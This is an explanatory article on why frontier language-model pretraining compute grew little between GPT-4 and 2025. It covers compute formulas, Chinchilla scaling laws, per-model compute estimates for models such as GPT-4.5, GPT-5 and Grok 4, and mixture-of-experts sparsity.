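# Why frontier pretraining runs grew little in scale between GPT-4 and 2025

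## What pretraining is and how its size is measured

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and produces more text, one small piece at a time. Its developer trains it in stages. In pretraining, the first and usually the longest stage, the network learns to predict what comes next in a very large body of text. For several years developers improved their models largely by making this stage bigger. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, used about a hundred times more computing for each generation from GPT-1 to GPT-4, which came out in March 2023. Over the next two and a half years, most of the leading models grew very little by that measure. Researchers disagree about the reasons, and following their arguments requires understanding a few quantities.

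### The stages of training

Text enters the model as tokens, which are on average somewhat shorter than an English word. The dataset in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) contained 16.2 billion words of web text, which became 22.9 billion tokens, or about 1.4 per word. The model consists of parameters, numbers that training adjusts in small steps to improve the predictions. GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, has 175 billion parameters.

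Pretraining produces a base model, which can continue almost any passage plausibly but is an unreliable assistant, since it may well respond to a question by writing more questions. Post-training is everything done after pretraining. It includes fine-tuning on examples of good answers and reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training adjusts it toward the attempts that score well. The score may reflect the preferences of human raters or an automatic check, such as whether a program passes its tests. OpenAI's *GPT-4.5 System Card* (2025) lists both fine-tuning and reinforcement learning from human feedback among the methods used for that model. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, says that a model gains its knowledge in pretraining and that post-training lets it use that knowledge. Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, goes further in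 *Perplexity and Intelligence*, arguing that most other techniques in modern AI harness an intelligence that comes from training a predictor on a very large corpus.

Until about September 2024, pretraining used about 100 times more computing than post-training for most language models, according to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025). For those models, the size of the pretraining run is therefore nearly the same as the size of the whole training run.

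### Two ways to count the computing

Training compute is measured in FLOP. One FLOP is a single arithmetic operation, such as an addition or a multiplication. A model's training compute is the total FLOP of the final run that produced it, excluding earlier experiments and failed runs. Chip makers use a similar-looking unit, FLOP per second, to quote speed.

Anyone who knows a model's size and the amount of text it processed can estimate the total with a short formula:

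C ≈ 6 × N × D

Here C is training compute, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens, with repeated text counted each time. Kaplan and colleagues derive the 6 by counting the operations per parameter for each token. In the forward pass, the token goes through the network and each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition, which makes 2 FLOP. The backward pass then carries the prediction error back through the network and calculates how to adjust each parameter. This takes about twice as much arithmetic, adding 4 FLOP for a total of 6.

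The formula leaves out some of the computation in attention, the operation that relates each token to the others in the passage. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the paper that introduced GPT-3, also omits attention because it typically accounts for less than 10% of the total. The paper reports 174.6 billion parameters and 300 billion training tokens for the largest GPT-3 model, so the formula gives 3.14 × 10²³ FLOP. The largest model in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) has 405 billion parameters and was trained on 15.6 trillion tokens, which gives 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

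Both of those models are dense, so every token passes through every parameter. In a mixture-of-experts model, each token passes through only a few of many parallel sub-networks, and N stands for the active parameters, those a single token uses. *ÜberWeb* (2026) follows this standard practice in its table of open models. The compute calculation for reinforcement learning has more terms. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) adds the compute used to generate the attempts, to run them through a reference model for comparison, and to adjust the model.

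The other route starts from the machines:

C ≈ chips × peak FLOP per second × share of peak achieved × seconds

Outsiders usually have to guess the share of peak. Chips spend much of their time waiting for data from memory or from one another, and *Estimation*, the guide to the model database kept by the research group Epoch AI, puts the usual share at 30 to 50% for large runs. Smaller runs can do better. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), a project that used 128 Nvidia H100 chips, each chip averaged 558 trillion FLOP per second, or 56% of its rated peak of 989 trillion. Because of this uncertainty, Epoch AI prefers to count operations when a developer has disclosed enough to do so. When neither method is possible, it sometimes infers compute from a model's benchmark scores, but warns against using those estimates to study how benchmark scores depend on compute.

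### GPT-4 by both routes

OpenAI has never published the size of GPT-4. The commonly used figures come from Patel and Wong (2023), *GPT-4 Architecture, Infrastructure, Training Dataset, Costs, Vision, MoE*, a report for subscribers of the semiconductor research firm SemiAnalysis, whose details soon leaked. According to The Decoder's *GPT-4 architecture, datasets, costs and more leaked*, the report describes a mixture-of-experts model with about 1.8 trillion total parameters. A summary titled *Leaked Details on GPT-4* lists about 280 billion active parameters, 13 trillion tokens including repeats, and a run of 90 to 100 days on about 25,000 Nvidia A100 chips. All these figures are estimates from unnamed sources.

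Counting operations gives:

6 × 280 billion × 13 trillion ≈ 2.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP

For the hardware route, Nvidia rates the A100 at 312 trillion FLOP per second in the 16-bit arithmetic usual for training. The leaked account puts the share of peak at 32 to 36%, which is low partly because failures kept forcing the run back to an earlier saved state. With 34% and 95 days, or 8.2 million seconds:

25,000 × 312 trillion × 0.34 × 8.2 million ≈ 2.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP

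The low ends of the leaked ranges give 1.9 × 10²⁵ and the high ends 2.4 × 10²⁵.

This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. Both sets of inputs come from the same leak, and analysts normally calculate the share of peak by dividing a run's total FLOP by what the chips could have done at full speed, so the figures may match partly because one was calculated from the other. Replacing the leaked share with Epoch AI's general range of 30 to 50% gives 1.9 to 3.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which is somewhat reassuring, but the chip count and number of days still come from SemiAnalysis. Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030* also gives about 2 × 10²⁵. However, Epoch AI's database guide names GPT-4 as an example of a "speculative" entry, a category with a nominal 90% range of a factor of 31 in either direction. Even a twofold error, which would hardly affect a comparison with a hundredfold jump,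 would matter a good deal for a claim that a later model used less than three times GPT-4's compute.

### Loss, and how it falls with scale

Developers track pretraining by its loss, the model's average error in predicting the next token of text it was not trained on. In Raschka's example, a model assigns a 20% probability to "chocolate" as the next word after "I really like". If the next word is "chocolate", the loss on that word is the negative natural logarithm of 0.2, or about 1.6. At a probability of 50%, the loss would be about 0.7. The model's loss on a test text, also known as cross-entropy or log-perplexity, is the average over all the tokens, and a lower loss is better.

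A scaling law is a fitted formula that predicts this number before anyone pays for the run. The best known comes from Google's laboratory DeepMind. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models, from 70 million to over 16 billion parameters, on 5 to 500 billion tokens, and fitted

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the loss at the end of pretraining, and N and D are again parameters and tokens. E is the loss that even an ideal model would have, because no one can predict every next word of natural text. A/N^α is the loss added by the model's limited size, and B/D^β is the loss added by the limited amount of training text. The constants A and B set how large these two terms are, and the exponents α and β set how quickly they shrink as N and D grow. All five constants come from fitting the curve to observed losses.

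*Chinchilla Scaling* (Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024) later reconstructed 240 of the data points from a published chart and refitted the formula to them, obtaining E = 1.82, A = 482, α = 0.348, B = 2,085 and β = 0.366. For a model with 70 billion parameters trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, the formula gives a loss of about 1.97, of which the two penalties contribute roughly 0.08 each.

That the penalties come out nearly equal is no accident, because 70 billion and 1.4 trillion are close to the best use of that much compute. With C fixed, D equals C/6N, so every extra parameter costs some tokens. A very large model then sees too little text, and a very small one lacks the capacity to use the text it sees. Compute-optimal describes the split between the two with the lowest loss. Substituting C/6N for D in the formula and setting the derivative to zero puts the optimum where

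αA/N^α = βB/D^β

If α and β are about equal, as they roughly are in both fits of the data, this rearranges to D/N ≈ (B/A)^(1/α). Compute does not appear in this expression, so the best number of tokens per parameter is almost the same for a small run and a huge one. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) calculates that with exponents near 0.35, the ratio is 20 when B is 2.85 times A. This value is empirical, measured on particular text and a particular kind of dense model. The projections in Hoffmann and colleagues' table stay close to it, from 20.2 billion tokens for a model with 1 billion parameters to 21.2 trillion tokens for one with 1 trillion.

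Hoffmann and colleagues estimated the optimal ratio of training tokens to parameters in three ways. Two gave about 20 tokens per parameter, but the constants they published for the formula implied about 70. Besiroglu and colleagues traced the discrepancy to a fitting procedure that had stopped too early, and the original team confirmed this. The corrected fit also gives about 20.

Under an earlier law from Kaplan and colleagues, a developer with ten times the compute should make the model 5.5 times larger but use only 1.8 times as much text. Developers of large models in 2020 and 2021 roughly followed this approach, and GPT-3 was trained on fewer than two tokens per parameter. Hoffmann and colleagues attributed the difference between the two laws partly to the learning-rate schedule, which makes training steps smaller toward the end of a run. Kaplan's team had used the same schedule for all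 runs, which made training on less text look worse than it needed to. Hoffmann's team at DeepMind then tested its own law by training Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens, on the same compute as the laboratory's earlier Gopher, which had 280 billion parameters and 300 billion tokens. Chinchilla answered 67.6% of the questions correctly on MMLU, a broad exam-style benchmark, against 60.0% for Gopher. The team acknowledged that this was a single pair of large runs, but the result is hard to reconcile with the earlier law.

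At 20 tokens per parameter, the compute formula becomes C ≈ 120N². A dense model trained with GPT-4's estimated compute would reach its lowest loss with about 420 billion parameters and 8.5 trillion tokens, and a hundred times more compute would call for ten times as many of each. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) stresses that the ratio only minimizes loss for a given amount of training compute. A company that expects many users has reason to train a smaller model on more tokens.

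### The hundredfold convention

OpenAI's version numbers informally tracked training compute. Epoch AI finds that compute rose around 100-fold with each whole GPT number up to GPT-4, and Patel and Wong report that OpenAI aimed for that increase between GPT-3 and GPT-4. OpenAI staff described the same convention in public remarks about training GPT-4.5. A half step would then mean a tenfold increase. The convention was loose, since the estimates above put GPT-4's training compute at about 70 times GPT-3's.

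By that calculation, GPT-5 should have needed about 2 × 10²⁷ FLOP. *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, an article in Transformer, a publication on AI and policy, also put the expected figure at around 10²⁷. No model of that size appeared. OpenAI released GPT-4.5, its largest model to date, in February 2025, and followed it in August with GPT-5, which very likely used less training compute. Epoch AI estimates that most leading models in the two and a half years after GPT-4, including Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and OpenAI's o3, used less than three times GPT-4's compute. At the fivefold annual growth Epoch AI gives for the most compute-intensive models, compute would have increased more than 50-fold over that period. Leading models still improved, and GPT-5 outperformed GPT-4.5 on many useful tasks, including coding.

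## How large the training runs of 2023 to 2025 were

Whether growth in pretraining scale paused after GPT-4 depends on which models one looks at, and on figures that most developers have not published. The table gives training compute for eleven models in units of 10²⁵ FLOP. Except for GPT-5, the central figures come from Epoch AI's list of notable models, whose entries run to September 2025. Llama 3.1 405B is the only finished model in the table whose developer, Meta, published both the parameter count and the number of training tokens. Meta also announced both figures for Llama 4 Behemoth while still training it.

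| Model | Release | Training compute (10²⁵ FLOP) | Multiple of GPT-4 | Range (10²⁵ FLOP) | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (OpenAI) | March 2023 | 2.1 | 1 | 1.9 to 3.2 | Estimated from leaked chip count and run length |
| Gemini 1.0 Ultra (Google DeepMind) | December 2023 | 5.0 | 2.4 | – | Estimated from hardware details and benchmark scores |
| GPT-4o (OpenAI) | May 2024 | 3.8 | 1.8 | 1 to 5 | Estimated from benchmark scores |
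| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (Anthropic) | June 2024 | 2.7 | 1.3 | 1 to 4 | Estimated from benchmark scores |
| Llama 3.1 405B (Meta) | July 2024 | 3.8 | 1.8 | – | Disclosed parameters and tokens |
| Grok 3 (xAI) | February 2025 | 35 | 17 | – | Estimated from company statements on chips and time |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (Anthropic) | February 2025 | 3.3 | 1.6 | 1.1 to 10 | Estimated from remarks on cost |
| GPT-4.5 (OpenAI) | February 2025 | 21 | 10 | 9 to 70 | Estimated from cluster size and run length |
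| Llama 4 Behemoth (Meta) | April 2025, preview only | 5.2 | 2.5 | – | Disclosed parameters and tokens, training unfinished |
| Grok 4 (xAI) | July 2025 | 50 | 24 | 10 to 100 | Estimated by scaling up from Grok 3 |
| GPT-5 (OpenAI) | August 2025 | about 5 | about 2.4 | very likely below GPT-4.5 | Rough calculation from GPT-4o's figure, explained below |

The ranges were derived in different ways. GPT-4o's range spans the 10th to 90th percentiles of Epoch AI's estimate. GPT-4's range is calculated from the leaked chip count and run length, assuming the chips ran at the usual 30 to 50% of peak speed. Grok 4's range spans the competing estimates of xAI's largest run that Transformer reported. Epoch AI inferred Claude 3.7 Sonnet's training compute from Anthropic's comments that the model cost "a few tens of millions of dollars" to train.

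That remark about cost is useful because it is one of the few first-hand statements about a leading model. At $2 an hour for an H100, $30 million buys 15 million hours. If each chip reaches 40% of its peak of 989 trillion FLOP per second, the total is 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP, the same as GPT-4. For $50 million, the total would be 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, described the cost of Claude 3.5 Sonnet similarly.

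### Pretraining and reinforcement learning in the totals

The central figures are totals for all stages of training. Including the later stages makes little difference for models up to mid-2024, but it matters for reasoning models, which developers train with reinforcement learning to work through a problem at length before answering. For OpenAI's early reasoning models, from o1-preview to the December 2024 version of o3, Epoch AI assumed that this extra training took between 1 and 30% of the base model's compute. The Chinese developer DeepSeek published enough detail for a narrower estimate of its own models. Epoch AI estimates 3.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP for its base model V3 and 4.0 × 10²⁴ for R1, the reasoning model built on V3, so the extra training was about 15% of R1's total.

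xAI's launch presentation for Grok 4 showed the same amount of pretraining as for Grok 3, with the added compute going to reinforcement learning. If so, reinforcement learning used about 1.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, or 30%, of Grok 4's total training compute, and the largest known pretraining run of the period was Grok 3's.

The Grok 4 total is also uncertain. Epoch AI estimates that xAI used 246 million H100-hours at a cost of $490 million, but warns that these numbers rest on xAI's public statements, which are often vague. To perform 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP in that time, the chips would have had to run at 57% of their 16-bit peak. That is above the usual range for large runs, though lower-precision arithmetic, which the chips perform faster, could explain it. At 30 to 50% of the 16-bit peak, the total would be 2.6 to 4.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP, and even the low end of that range is twelve times GPT-4's total.

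### The largest runs and the leading models

Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, estimates that training compute for frontier language models has grown by a factor of 5 a year since 2020. It counts a model as frontier if it was among the five with the most training compute when it was released, regardless of performance. In September 2025, Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models* still used the top ten. The change probably matters little, because a 2024 Epoch AI analysis found similar growth rates for every cutoff from the top one to the top twenty.

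That analysis also included a simple test of the trend. Starting from GPT-3 in May 2020, growth by a factor of 4 a year would put the largest run at about 1 × 10²⁵ FLOP by March 2023, and growth by a factor of 5 would put it at 3 × 10²⁵. GPT-4 falls between the two. For February 2025, the same rates give 2.2 × 10²⁶ and 6.3 × 10²⁶, and Grok 3 falls between those. For July 2025, they give 3.7 × 10²⁶ and 1.2 × 10²⁷, and Grok 4 is within that range, toward the lower end. The largest runs therefore roughly followed the old trend, perhaps growing by a factor nearer 4 a year than 5.

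The largest training runs grew unevenly. After Gemini 1.0 Ultra in December 2023, no model on Epoch AI's list used more compute until Grok 3, released fourteen months later, used seven times as much. At the end of 2024, someone looking only at released models would have concluded that the largest runs had stopped growing. Release dates exaggerate the gap somewhat, since OpenAI probably trained GPT-4.5 between May and September 2024. In September 2026, Epoch AI's public summary still listed Grok 4 as the largest known run, although the summary was less up to date than the group's pages on data centers and may have missed a larger one.

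Compute for the leading models hardly grew. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released a week after Grok 3, used less than a tenth of Grok 3's estimated compute, at a time when Anthropic's models were consistently ahead of OpenAI's at coding. The largest runs could grow while compute for the leading models stayed nearly flat because the models with the most compute were often not the best ones. Epoch AI gives the example of Llama 4 Behemoth, which it says used more than three times GPT-4's compute without clearly beating its rivals, though its own figures put Behemoth at only 2.5 times. Grok 4 is a better example. According to Transformer, observers did not judge it markedly better than GPT-5 or Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, which they believed were smaller.

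"Pause" thus fairly describes the compute behind the leading models, but not the largest runs. It also applies only to final runs. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimate that OpenAI spent around $5 billion on compute for research and development in 2024, of which only about $500 million went to the final runs of released models. The rest paid for experiments, synthetic data and other research. Epoch AI expected the total to rise to about $9 billion in 2025, and it thinks GPT-5 probably took more compute to develop than GPT-4.5, including experiments.

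### How firm the figures for leading models are

Several of the leading models of 2025 have no reliable compute estimate. In mid-2025 Epoch AI listed Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3 as probably above 10²⁵ FLOP, without estimating either more precisely. Its speculative estimate for Claude Opus 4 was 1.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, with a likely range of 0.5 to 2 × 10²⁶. If that is right, Opus 4 used seven times GPT-4's compute and is an exception to the pattern. The later list, which is the source of the table's central figures, does not include Opus 4.

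For other models, Epoch AI estimates training compute from benchmark scores. Using models whose compute it knows, it fits an S-shaped curve for each benchmark, relating score to compute. It then reads off the compute that corresponds to the unknown model's score and takes the median across benchmarks. To check the method, it hid the compute of known models and estimated it the same way. The estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. The method put Llama 3.1 405B at 2.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP instead of 3.8 × 10²⁵, and an earlier DeepSeek model at 4.6 times its true value.

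An error of a factor of 2.2 could move GPT-4o from 1.8 to 4 times GPT-4's compute, so the statement that most leading models stayed below three times GPT-4 is only approximate. The same error would still leave GPT-4o far below Grok 3, so it does not change the finding that the largest runs were well above the leading models. The method also tends to overestimate compute for newer models, because improved training methods let them reach a given score with less compute than the older models on the curve. Correcting for this would make the growth in the leading models even smaller.

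### Estimating GPT-4.5

OpenAI has not disclosed GPT-4.5's parameter count, training tokens or training compute. Epoch AI had better evidence about the hardware than about the model, so it estimated the training compute from the hardware. It used satellite images of a Microsoft data center in Goodyear, Arizona, and a third-party estimate to put the cluster at 40,000 to 100,000 H100s, and it estimated that the run lasted 90 to 165 days. Both ranges run from the 10th to the 90th percentile.

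Taking the geometric middle of both ranges gives about 63,000 chips and 122 days, or 10.5 million seconds:

63,000 × 989 trillion × 0.32 × 10.5 million ≈ 2.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP

Assuming 32% of peak reproduces the central estimate in the table, while 40% gives 2.6 × 10²⁶. The smallest cluster, the shortest run and 30% of peak give 9 × 10²⁵, a little over four times GPT-4. The largest cluster, the longest run and 50% of peak give 7 × 10²⁶, or 34 times GPT-4. Both extremes are unlikely, since each requires three inputs to be far off in the same direction. Even so, the calculation can confirm the popular figure of ten times GPT-4 only to within a factor of two or three.

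Another weakness is that the estimate relies on images of one site, Goodyear. Lockwood, in *GPT 4.5*, quotes Amin Tootoonchian, OpenAI's chief system architect, as saying that the company had to train across several clusters because the compute it needed "was not available as part of one cluster". The clusters may all have been in Goodyear, but if some were elsewhere, the images would miss them and the estimated total would be too low. Training across clusters can also lower the share of peak performance that the chips reach, which would reduce the total.

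Other estimates that GPT-4.5 used ten times GPT-4's compute add less support than their number suggests. *OpenAI's GPT-4.5 Goes Big* infers "possibly 10x" from OpenAI's remark that each new order of magnitude of compute brings new capabilities. Interconnects' *GPT-4.5* reaches the same multiple by assuming five times the parameters and twice the data, and acknowledges that these assumptions are not based on released numbers. It also suggests about 600 billion active parameters, which is only about twice the leaked figure for GPT-4. With twice the data, that would give roughly four times the compute.

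In mid-2025, Epoch AI estimated from benchmark scores that GPT-4.5 was trained with 6.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, about three times as much as GPT-4. Its later estimate, based on hardware, is more than three times higher. (Epoch AI lowered its estimate for Grok 3 from 4.6 × 10²⁶ to 3.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP.) The hardware estimate is better for judging how much GPT-4.5 gained from its compute, because an estimate from benchmark scores assumes a normal return on compute and so will be too low for any model that performs worse than its size would predict. Epoch AI does not seem to have revised its GPT-4.5 estimate since, and Denain and Wu used the same estimate of OpenAI's 2024 runs in March 2026.

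### Estimating GPT-5

Before GPT-5 came out, AI Futures Project's *Making sense of OpenAI's models* predicted that GPT-5 would be GPT-4.5, or a new model of similar size, with extensive post-training. It forecast that GPT-5 would use about $2 billion of compute, or 10²⁷ FLOP. That was probably far too high. The central estimate for GPT-4.5 is about a fifth as much, and Epoch AI thinks GPT-5 used less than GPT-4.5, though it calls the exact numbers uncertain. The forecast was based on the assumption that OpenAI would spend what it could afford on a single run, which is a risky way to estimate any model's compute.

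The rough figure in the table assumes that pretraining GPT-5's base model took about as much compute as GPT-4o, or 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Adding 30% for reinforcement learning, the top of Epoch AI's range for the earlier reasoning models, gives 4.9 × 10²⁵. If OpenAI had scaled up reinforcement learning until post-training made up 60% of the total, the total would be 9.5 × 10²⁵, still less than half the central estimate for GPT-4.5. To match that estimate, post-training would have needed 4.5 times as much compute as pretraining.

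So the ranking of GPT-4.5 above GPT-5 in training compute is more certain than either estimate, though it could still be wrong if GPT-4.5 was near the bottom of its range and GPT-5 had far more reinforcement learning than outsiders suppose. The totals also depend on what is counted. As Epoch AI points out, OpenAI may have used a larger model to write training data for a smaller one, and the usual definition leaves the larger model's compute out of the smaller one's total.

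### Whether GPT-4o and GPT-5.1 share a base model

The calculation for GPT-5 assumes a base model on the scale of GPT-4o's. Many outside analysts go further and believe that OpenAI used a single pretraining run for all its main models from GPT-4o (May 2024) to GPT-5.1 (November 2025), with GPT-4.5 trained separately. OpenAI has not confirmed this, and the evidence is indirect.

A model's knowledge cutoff is the date at which its training text ends. OpenAI gives October 2023 for GPT-4o, June 2024 for GPT-4.1 and September 2024 for GPT-5 and GPT-5.1. AI Futures Project took different cutoffs as a sign of different base models, and so counted GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 separately. But a developer can also move the cutoff by continuing to pretrain an existing base model on newer text, a step often called mid-training. AI Futures Project accepts that this may happen and would call the result a new base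 model, so the dispute is partly about terminology. The distinction matters for scale because this kind of update needs much less compute than a new run.

A shared training cutoff does not prove that two models share a base model. GPT-4.5 and GPT-4o both have an October 2023 cutoff, but GPT-4.5 launched at fifteen times GPT-4o's launch price for input and ten times for output, so the two are very unlikely to be the same size.

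Prices fit the single-run theory better. OpenAI charged $10 per million output tokens for GPT-4o in late 2024 and the same for GPT-5 and GPT-5.1. The price rose to $14 with GPT-5.2 in December 2025, when the knowledge cutoff also jumped to August 2025. But prices reflect profit margins and chip costs as well as model size, so a larger model on better hardware could sell at the same price.

The most direct evidence comes from informal tests in which independent researchers asked the models about people who had died in different months and plotted the share of correct answers by date of death. GPT-4.1, GPT-5 and GPT-5.1 all show a dip for deaths in late 2023. GPT-4o would show such a dip if it were trained further on newer text, because training data always contains little about the last months before its cutoff and the newer text would mostly cover later events. GPT-5.2 doesn't show the dip,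 which suggests it came from a different pretraining run.

Critics have objected that accuracy in such a test depends on both a model's knowledge and its willingness to guess. GPT-5.2 scored about half as well as GPT-5.1, and they argue that post-training that taught it to admit ignorance could have caused much of the fall. The testers responded by counting how often each model guessed, and found that the rate had not dropped enough to explain the result. Another objection is that OpenAI designed GPT-4o to handle text, images and sound in one network, while GPT-5 lacks some of those abilities. This would fit GPT-5 being descended from GPT-4.1 instead.

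Cost may also have been a reason to train a new base model. OpenAI spent about $1.8 billion on running its models in 2024, several times the cost of its final training runs, so a new base model that was even moderately cheaper to run could have paid for itself within months. But a new base model would also require repeating and retuning all the post-training, and a company under pressure to release may well prefer a base it already knows.

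Based on the recall tests, GPT-4.1, GPT-5 and GPT-5.1 likely share an origin, and it is somewhat less likely that this origin goes back to GPT-4o. If GPT-4o, o1, o3 and GPT-5 all share it, their small pretraining scale reflects a single decision that OpenAI made before May 2024 and then built on for a year and a half.

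## Counting mixture-of-experts models: active and total parameters

The compute figures so far count only active parameters, the ones a model uses on a given token. GPT-4 and several later mixture-of-experts models store far more parameters than that. Such models are called sparse, and a sparser model reaches a lower loss for the same FLOP. If developers made their models much sparser after GPT-4, the models could have grown even though their FLOP figures stayed flat.

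### How a token passes through the experts

All these models are transformers, stacks of layers that each work in two steps. Attention brings in information from other tokens, and a feed-forward network then processes each token separately. A mixture-of-experts layer replaces the single feed-forward network with many smaller ones, the experts. DeepSeek-AI (2024), in *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report*, describes a typical design, with 256 experts to choose from in most layers and one shared expert that every token uses. For each token, represented by a vector u, the layer does the following:

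1. It compares u with a learned vector for each of the 256 experts, by taking the dot product and squeezing the result into a score between 0 and 1.
2. It adds a small correction, or bias, to each score and selects the eight experts with the highest sums.
3. It takes the original scores of those eight, without the bias, and divides each by their total. This gives eight weights g that add up to 1.
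4. It runs u through the eight selected experts and the shared one, and adds up the results:

output = u + F_shared(u) + Σ g_i F_i(u)

The bias keeps the experts about equally busy. Without a correction like this, the layer can end up sending most tokens to a few experts while the chips that hold the others sit idle. After every training step, DeepSeek's software lowers the bias of each overloaded expert by a fixed amount and raises the bias of each underloaded one. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes a successor that keeps this basic design but changes the scoring function. In its first few layers, it also assigns experts by a fixed rule based on the token's identity.

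The compute formula uses active parameters because the 248 experts that a token skips do no arithmetic for it in either the forward or the backward pass. Abnar, Shah and colleagues (2025) find in *Parameters vs FLOPs* that this formula estimates compute well for sparse models.

Kimi K2, a 2025 model from the Chinese company Moonshot, has 1.04 trillion total parameters but only 32.6 billion active ones. According to the Kimi Team's *Kimi K2* (2025), it has 384 selectable experts and one shared expert in each of 60 layers. Each expert has about 44 million parameters (three matrices of 7,168 by 2,048), so together the experts have 1.02 trillion. Each token uses nine experts per layer, which total 24 billion parameters across the 60 layers. Attention and the other parts that every token uses make up the rest of the active total.

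Memory use depends on total parameters, because any expert may process the next token. At one byte per parameter, K2 takes up 1.04 terabytes, the memory of 13 H100 chips. A dense model with the same compute per token would fit on one chip.

Stored knowledge also seems to depend largely on total parameters. Abnar and colleagues cite earlier work in which adding experts kept improving memorization, while reasoning leveled off. In *Knowledge Index of Noah's Ark* (2026), a test of specialized knowledge, sparse Qwen models beat dense ones with the same number of active parameters. But total parameters don't fully measure ability. When Abnar and colleagues compared models with equal loss, sparsity made no difference on most types of task, but denser models did better at reading comprehension, perhaps because they do more computation per token.

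### Five models compared

The table applies the compute formula to five models. The GPT-4 figures come from the leak described earlier. *The Llama 4 Herd* (2026) gives the parameter counts that Meta announced for Behemoth, and Lockwood's notes on *Llama 4* put its training text at over 30 trillion tokens.

| Model | Active parameters | Total parameters | Share active | Tokens | Training compute (10²⁵ FLOP) | Tokens per active parameter |
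|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 280 billion | 1.8 trillion | 1 in 6 | 13 trillion | 2.2 | 46 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 405 billion | 405 billion | all | 15.6 trillion | 3.8 | 39 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 37 billion | 671 billion | 1 in 18 | 14.8 trillion | 0.33 | 400 |
| Kimi K2 | 32.6 billion | 1.04 trillion | 1 in 32 | 15.5 trillion | 0.30 | 475 |
| Llama 4 Behemoth | 288 billion | about 2 trillion | 1 in 7 | 30 trillion | 5.2 | 104 |

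Llama 3.1 405B has the most active parameters and the fewest total parameters. K2 has 55% more total parameters than DeepSeek-V3 but took slightly less compute to train. Behemoth has the most total parameters and used the most training tokens and FLOP. Its lead over GPT-4 ranges from 3% in active parameters to a factor of 2.4 in FLOP. Using K2's total instead of active parameters in the compute formula would put its training compute at 9.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP, 32 times too high, and make K2 look like a much larger run than Llama 3.1 405B.

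For GPT-4, the total is more certain than the active count. According to The Decoder, the leak describes 16 experts of about 111 billion parameters each, with two used per token, plus roughly 55 billion parameters for attention. That makes 1.83 trillion parameters in total and 277 billion active. An earlier rumor, from the programmer George Hotz, was that GPT-4 had eight experts of 220 billion parameters each. The total would be almost the same, but if each token used two of those experts, at least 440 billion parameters would be active, and training on 13 trillion tokens would have taken 3.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP or more. The later account is more detailed and probably more accurate. If Hotz was right, compute grew even less after GPT-4 than the standard figures show.

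### How much compute sparsity saves

Abnar and colleagues, at Apple, trained sparse models of many sizes on fixed compute budgets. At every budget, the sparser models reached a lower loss. The best sparse model had more total parameters than the best dense one but fewer active parameters, and it used the compute this freed to train on more text. The team extended the scaling law of Hoffmann and colleagues to

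L = e + a/N^α + b/D^β + c/(1−S)^λ + d/((1−S)^δ N^γ)

N is now total parameters, and S is the share of experts that a token skips. The first three terms are familiar. The fitted λ is negative, so the fourth term shrinks as S rises. The last term lets the effect of sparsity depend on the model's size. This matters when memory limits the total number of parameters, because making a small model sparser eventually leaves too few active, and the loss rises again.

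In *Towards Greater Leverage*, Tian, Chen and colleagues (2025) at the Chinese company Ant Group trained over 300 models and calculated how much more compute a dense model needs than a sparse one to reach the same loss. For a budget of 10²² FLOP and a sparse model with 3.1% of its experts active, their fitted formula predicts that the dense model needs more than 7 times as much. They tested this by training two models on the same trillion tokens, a sparse one with 0.85 billion active parameters out of 17.5 billion and a dense one with 6.1 billion. The sparse model reached a slightly lower loss with about a seventh of the compute. This is good evidence at that scale, but the sparse run used only about 5 × 10²¹ FLOP, roughly a ten-thousandth of Behemoth's compute.

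Researchers disagree about whether the compute saving from sparsity grows with scale. Tian and colleagues find that it does, which would make the saving at GPT-4's scale larger than any they measured. Abnar and colleagues saw no clear difference between compute budgets. *Generalization and Scaling Laws for Mixture-of-Experts Transformers* (2026) suggests on theoretical grounds that extra experts mainly change the constants in a scaling law and not its exponents. In that case, sparsity would reduce the compute needed by roughly the same factor at every scale.

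For comparisons with GPT-4, the Kimi Team's experiments are more useful, because they compare sparse models with one another. The team kept eight experts active and varied the total number. Reaching a loss of 1.5 with 48 times as many experts as a token uses took 1.69 times less compute than with 8 times as many, 1.39 times less than with 16 and 1.15 times less than with 32. K2 has the ratio of 48. GPT-4, with two of its 16 experts active, had a ratio of 8. (The ratio for parameters is lower than for experts because every token uses the attention parameters.)

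### Limits on sparsity

Not all savings in FLOP become savings in time or money. In *Compute-Optimal Is Not Cluster-Optimal*, Sarkar, Tang and Zha (2026) of Amazon also found that with a fixed number of FLOP, loss kept falling up to the sparsest models they considered, which had 98.5% of parameters inactive. They then fixed the hardware and time instead, at four servers of Nvidia B200 chips for five days. Models with more than 96% of parameters inactive ran so inefficiently that the servers could not deliver the required FLOP in time. The best design for that cluster was less sparse, with a predicted loss 0.031 lower than the sparsest model's.

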